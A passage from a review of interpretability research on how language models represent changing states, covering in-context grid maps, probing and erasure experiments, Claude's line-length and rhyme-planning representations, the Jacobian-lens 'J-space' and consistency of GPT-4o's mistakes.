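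The copying account is also incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, mixed walks from two competing layouts and found both in the activations at once, in directions at right angles to each other. They consider this hard to explain by copying alone, although mixing in neighbours from both layouts might produce something similar. Their edits to the activations are better evidence. Transferring late-layer activations from one prompt to another carried over almost all of the model's preference for one layout. Pushing activations along the difference between the layouts moved predictions the intended way, while control edits did not. They conclude that copying and some inference of the layout run in parallel.

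### Inert and deployable maps

A model can continue the walk just by copying, so success is a poor test of a map. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore asked whether models could use the map for something else. They call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. A representation is inert if it is readable but doesn't help cause the response, so an inert map doesn't count as a state representation.

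The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. The layouts were four-by-four and five-by-five grids, and lines of 16 and 25 words. All four models generally formed maps of these layouts, though some maps later got worse as the text grew longer.

The first test delayed the prediction by a few tokens. In one version, the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so the markers that begin the reply came between the last word and the prediction. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, even though their maps were about equally good in both, and longer walks didn't help. This fits the copying account, because an induction circuit looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text,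 and in the second version the current token is a formatting marker.

The second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, requires the model to apply a new rule to the map. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "name the word two places below", then gives another word and leaves the answer blank. Words two places apart never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer from there.

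The models did badly. Among the better results was an accuracy of about 40 percent on the four-by-four grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule. Even that is close to what guessing can achieve. For the one-step rule, a model could pick any neighbour it had seen in the walk. Twelve words have another word below them. Of these, two have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so the chance of a correct guess is

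$$\frac{2 \cdot \tfrac12 + 6 \cdot \tfrac13 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14}{12} = \frac13.$$

The corresponding figure is 31.2 percent for the five-by-five grid, 53.3 percent for the shorter line and 52.1 percent for the longer one.

Lepori and colleagues give no guessing baseline for the two-step rule, but their prompts allow a different shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the rule links the eight words in the top half to the eight in the bottom half. Six example pairs use 12 words, and the question uses another. A model could rule out those 13 words, guess among the remaining three, and would be right a third of the time.

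When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 percent on the four-by-four grid, so difficulty with the rule itself doesn't explain these scores. Lepori and colleagues also compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The energy was higher in the pairs, which means that the map present in the walk didn't carry over fully to the pairs, where the model had to use it.

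### Reasoning models on lines and grids

A model that reasons in writing can also solve the problem by listing each word's neighbours, rebuilding the grid from the lists and counting two places down. Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with walks of 1,500 words for grids and 1,500 neighbouring pairs for lines. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and the GPT-5 models set their own limit.

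These models did better than the open-weight ones on lines, where some were reasonably accurate with the one-step and two-step rules. On grids, their accuracy collapsed. Yet most of them predicted the next word of a walk well, especially on grids. A model's success at continuing a walk was therefore weak evidence that it could apply a rule to the layout.

Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so rebuilding the layout was the main obstacle. When Lepori and colleagues asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always identified a grid of the right size, which counted as correct even if they put every word in the wrong place. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the pairs linked one position to another, improved their scores on the main task but didn't make them perfect.

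More reasoning did not always help. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its scores substantially. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on its internal map instead of a faulty written one, but they could not check this. All four models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models reason through this task.

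### Worked examples from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt can improve performance without retraining. They used walks of 48 to 80 fruit names and a rule that moves two steps across the layout. Before the question, they placed up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. Every example came from a different "world", with the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't reuse an earlier map and could only learn how to approach this kind of task.

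In all nine models tested, accuracy rose with the number of examples and then levelled off. In the three Qwen3 models, it also rose when the examples came from layouts of a different shape, such as a triangular grid or one whose edges wrap around. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three examples, all with the same words in the same places.

Much of the improvement came from learning to avoid words already used. Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the order of the words in the final walk, which removed the information about which words are neighbours, and the Qwen3 models (4 to 14 billion parameters) still did almost as well. But on the four-by-four grid, when a model's answer was one of the three remaining words, it was right more than a third of the time, which is better than elimination alone would achieve.

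The evidence is stronger for newer closed models. Matsutani and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning turned off or set to low and answers limited to 16 tokens. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered their accuracy, so they were using the order of the words. With 32 examples, GPT-6.1-Terra answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, so it could apply an unfamiliar rule to an unfamiliar layout without writing out the steps. It is unknown whether it does this with an internal map like the one in the open-weight models.

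### The map moves

In the open-weight models, the researchers could check whether the examples had improved the map. They trained a linear probe that gives each word a position $z$ in a space of two dimensions (four for the grid with wrapped edges) and estimates the probability that words $u$ and $v$ are neighbours as

$$p_{u,v} = \sigma\big(\beta - \|z_u - z_v\|^2\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a learned threshold and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. They scored the probe by how often it ranks a neighbouring pair above a pair that are not neighbours, which would be 50 percent by chance.

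The examples did not make the map more accurate. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, on the four-by-four grid, the score was 78 percent without examples and 76 percent with 16. The map is much rougher than the boards that probes recovered from Othello-GPT, though 48 to 80 words give the model much less information.

Adding examples changed the map's place in the activations. Matsutani and colleagues compared the directions that the probe used with and without examples, on a scale from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. In the last layer, the overlap was 0.19 between no examples and 16 examples, and 0.88 between 16 and 32 examples. The map kept its shape, since the distances between words stayed nearly the same.

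The model needed the map when it read the question's example pairs, and with the examples, its representations of the fruit names there matched the layout better. At the point where it answered, the model also attended more to the walk and less to the pairs. This suggests that the examples partly repaired the weakness that Lepori and colleagues found.

To test whether the model used the map more, the researchers erased it much as Tang and colleagues had erased the removal tag, but moved every word to the map's average position. One erasure left other traces of the layout, so they repeated this up to 20 times with newly trained probes. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions at right angles to the map, with changes of the same size.

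The table shows how much each erasure lowered the correct answer's log probability in the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid. A drop of 0.1 means the probability fell by about a tenth.

| Erased directions | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Matsutani and colleagues compared the effects of erasing the map and erasing random directions in three Qwen3 models on five layouts. Erasing the map did less harm than erasing random directions when the prompt had no examples, but about twice as much when it had 16. The harm from erasing the map, relative to erasing random directions, increased in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

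In absolute terms, however, the damage from erasing the map increased in only eight of the 15 cases and decreased in the other seven, while the damage from random erasure decreased in all 15. The examples made the model less sensitive to disturbance in general, but not to the loss of the map. This is reasonable evidence that the model relied on the map more, though the effect is smaller than "relies on the map" might suggest.

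The erasure was also incomplete. In the middle layer, a new probe still scored about 70 percent with no examples and 68 percent with 16 examples, so most of the readable map remained. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much the model used the map.

Together, the two studies show that a model can fail to act on a good representation of the state, as the Manhattan network did. That network's position signal weakened on difficult routes, whereas here the map did not degrade, but the models had trouble connecting it to the question.

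### Othello, puzzles and web pages

Matsutani and colleagues also tried worked examples with Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models on three less artificial kinds of task. Performance improved on all three kinds, but the researchers did not examine or edit the activations, so the models may not have improved by using a map more.

In the Othello test, the prompt gave a list of moves without naming the game and asked for the next one. The worked examples came from other games, and a model could learn from them that the answer is always a square not yet on the list. A random choice among the empty squares is legal 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a random choice among all 64, so a model could improve a lot without tracking any disc's colour.

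The ARC-AGI puzzles show pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The worked examples followed different rules from the puzzle the model had to solve. The models rarely solved a whole puzzle, so the researchers counted the share of correctly coloured cells instead. By that measure, copying the input grid scores 51 percent on the first version of the benchmark and 57 percent on the second.

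The web tasks came from Mind2Web, in which a model receives part of a page's code and chooses the next action towards a goal, such as sorting products by price. The worked examples came from different websites, so the model could not reuse what it had read about one site's layout. The examples also showed the required answer format and what a sensible next action looks like, which could improve the score even if the model neither represented the new page better nor made more use of that representation.

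## Positions, plans and facts inside deployed models

The maps of invented layouts formed in open-weight models reading artificial prompts. There is less evidence from inside deployed models processing ordinary text, and most of it comes from Anthropic's studies of its own Claude models.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave open-weight Llama-2 models the names of places and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes recovered each place's approximate latitude and longitude. Other probes recovered approximate dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

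But a model can encode where Paris is without tracking anything that changes. If a circus in a story travels from Paris to Rome, both cities keep their coordinates, and the state to track is the circus's current location. The probes' success may also come more from word statistics than from the network's own processing.

A representation can affect a model's output without representing a state of the world. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when a text or picture refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. The direction represents a topic, not the condition of something that changes. Beckmann and Queloz put knowing facts and tracking changes in the same tier of understanding, but only tracking changes requires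 a state representation like the one in Othello-GPT.

### Counting characters in a line

Position in a line of text is a state, since it changes with every token. Many plain-text documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one, a model has to work out how long the current line is and whether the next word fits. It can't see the page, so it has to do this from tokens of different lengths.

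In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the length of the current line of text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the total as a point on a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Individual features cover different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different parts of its surroundings.

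A curve suits attention better than a straight scale would. Attention compares vectors by their dot product, and on a straight scale the largest count would give the largest product whether or not it matched. On a circle, which is a simplified version of the real curve, the count $n$ becomes

$$k_n = (\cos \omega n,\ \sin \omega n),$$

where $\omega$ sets the spacing. The dot product of $k_n$ and $k_m$ is $\cos \omega(n-m)$, which is largest when the counts are equal.

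The model also needs the distance to the edge of the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that attention heads estimate it by "twisting" the curve. On the circle, this would mean rotating each count by a fixed angle $\omega d$ before comparing it with the line width $W$. The result is

$$\cos \omega(n + d - W),$$

which is largest when exactly $d$ characters remain. Several heads with different values of $d$ could then show how much room is left.

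Suppose lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 33. Seven characters remain, so "rail" and the space before it would fit, but "station" and its space would not. If $r$ is the room left and $w$ is the length of the next word with its space, the line should break when $w > r$. Claude represents $r$ and $w$ in perpendicular directions, so the boundary $w = r$ is a straight line in the plane they form, and a linear readout can determine whether to break the line.

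Editing these representations changed the model's predictions of line breaks, which confirmed that it uses them. The researchers also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count, so Claude's record of its position is not fully robust.

Other models represent some quantities less neatly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found neat one-dimensional curves when the current token was enough to determine the quantity. When a model had to combine several positions or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or were incoherent. This makes it harder to generalise from the line-break study, because a changing state usually depends on earlier tokens.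 Claude's character count also depends on earlier tokens and still forms a neat curve, so such curves are possible in these cases but not guaranteed.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares open models on line breaking and reports that size alone does not determine how well they do it.

### A planned rhyme

The state of a text in progress can also include what is still to come, such as the word that will end a line of verse. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. *J-Space* (2026) mentions this among several earlier findings. Given a first line about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in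 "habit".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) show in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's plan for a rhyme can affect the words before it. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model's activations already represented "fight", and it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light". The edit also changed "coming" to "morning", which the model wrote before it reached the rhyme.

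### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for the word "fight" in the activations using a method they call the Jacobian lens. It identifies directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose one changes the activation vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, by a tiny amount. This slightly changes the final activations at that token and at later ones. For tiny changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix can describe it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts:

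$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over prompts matters because a direction might promote a word in a single prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

To read the activations, one compares them with all these directions and lists the words that score highest. To edit them, one can exchange two words. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions for the old and the new word, and let $c$ be the amounts of each in the activations $h$. The edit is

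$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the activations contain 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited ones contain 1 and 5, and everything outside these two directions stays the same.

Only a few of the directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of all patterns that a small number of directions can form together. They argue that the J-space works like a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a shared store that many processes in the brain can read.

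### Holding, altering and reusing a concept

A model can hold a concept in this space while writing about something else. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the top word in the readout was "orange". When it was told to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. However, just mentioning the concept in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so part of the effect may be priming.

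The stronger evidence comes from altering concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the readout in its middle layers includes "spider". After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

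Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and uses it to find the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Arithmetic is the clearest example of a state changing step by step. Given $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, Opus 4.5 answers 49. On a scale where the last layer is 100, the intermediate result 21 ranked first in the readout at about layer 71, and 42 did so about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. The model seems to make these updates one after another, whereas in the box stories models gathered the relevant instructions in parallel. Working this way also leaves few layers for further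 steps.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the same representation to answer different questions. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", and the model gave the answer for China each time. They ran 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them (40 percent), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit.

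Success rates behind that average differed widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not match the directions for the number words. This is a serious gap for state tracking, since many states are counts or positions.

Edits in these directions would also be expected to affect what a model says, because the method selects directions that do. The researchers therefore built representations of the unspoken concepts another way, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared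 with 28 percent for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's rate fell to 6 percent.

### Processing outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in these models' activations, and typically about 25 of its directions are active at a given token and layer.

The same information can be present both inside and outside the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied line breaking again, this time in Sonnet 4.5, and gave the model the same passage with three tasks. They then edited the J-space to change any number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows one of their 11 passages.

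| Task | Tokens with numbers in the readout | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | More than 20 | F | S |

All three tasks depend on the line's length, but numbers appear in the J-space only when the question requires them. When the model just continues the text, it uses a representation that this edit doesn't change.

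In a similar test with eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the J-space whatever the task. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" there, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" was readable during those last two tasks but had no effect on them, like the inert maps in open-weight models.

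Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements or finding answers in a passage. On school mathematics problems, the removal harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

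The J-space is poorly suited to keeping a full record of a situation. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the readout once the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. The readout therefore can't show which animals the model has read.

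A readout also doesn't show how concepts relate, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. One with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows only that these concepts are present. In a box story, a readout with "key", "coin" and "box" would not show the state, which consists of where each object is. The model could still look this up in the text, and the researchers note that the workspace therefore doesn't need to maintain state.

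The paper lists other limits. The lens covers only concepts whose names are single tokens, it finds little in the first third of the network, and some of its readouts make no sense to humans. The paper also leaves open what causes a concept to enter the J-space and how the space changes with a model's size.

Smaller open models have directions of this kind. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 percent of the words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 52 percent at that depth and 98.7 percent at a later layer. This test shows that the directions control what small models say, but not that the models keep intermediate results in them.

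### Consistent mistakes in GPT-4o

If a model keeps its information in one shared store, an error there should affect every answer that depends on it. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, used this idea to study OpenAI's GPT-4o by examining only its answers.

Mistakes are more useful than correct answers for telling whether two stores are separate. Two separate stores will always agree when both are accurate, but they should rarely make the same mistake. If a question has 50 equally likely wrong answers, two independent mistakes will match 2 percent of the time.

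GPT-4o made the same mistakes when Wolfram and Schein reworded a question or asked it in another language. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Such a model might place one town north of another in both English and French, then give latitudes that imply the opposite. Wolfram and Schein conclude that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

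The agreement across languages fits a finding about Claude. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in its middle layers. Swapping it for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Different wordings can therefore lead to the same internal representation. Matching mistakes don't prove this for GPT-4o, though, because a misconception that is common in the training data could produce the same error without a shared representation.

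The inconsistency is harder to interpret. GPT-4o may store the same information more than once, with different errors in each copy, or it may store it once and make different mistakes when working out different kinds of answer. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The line-length experiment shows that a model can hold separate copies of the same information. Claude used one representation of the length to break lines and another to answer questions, and changing the second did not affect the line breaks. An error in one could therefore leave the other intact, although the model nearly always did both tasks correctly in these passages.

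A model can thus use one store of information to answer many questions without keeping everything there. Two answers should agree when they draw on the same copy of the information, but may differ otherwise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how consistent current models are.

### Which cases get published

The successes with Claude don't show how often a large model represents a state in an orderly way, because researchers chose cases they had a good chance of reading. In fixed-width text, the correct character count is known at every token, and a planned rhyme is a single word with a known place in the line. For their main tests of hidden reasoning, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues chose intermediate concepts with single-token names, the only ones their lens can read directly.

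They also tested how much that choice matters. On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts had names of one to four tokens, the lens worked well for single-token names but much less well for longer ones. A different method, which learns a direction for each word from passages that lead up to it, worked about equally well at every length. So the concepts with long names were present, but a researcher using only the lens would have missed many of them.

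The studies are also not fully independent. Wes Gurnee is first author on the studies of places and dates, line breaks, and the J-space, and two of those three examined models from the same company.

If editing a representation changes a line break or a rhyme in the predicted way, the model uses that representation, however the researchers chose the example. But to estimate how common such representations are, researchers would have to pick a set of states in advance and report every result, including the failures. Bassi and Tomar came closer to this with four tasks, and their results were mixed. Levinson, who searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, also reported the candidates that failed.

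Selective publication may work in the opposite direction for behavioural tests, because it is more striking when a capable model fails a simple consistency check than when it passes. If so, the published evidence makes large models' internal representations look more orderly, and their answers less consistent, than they are.
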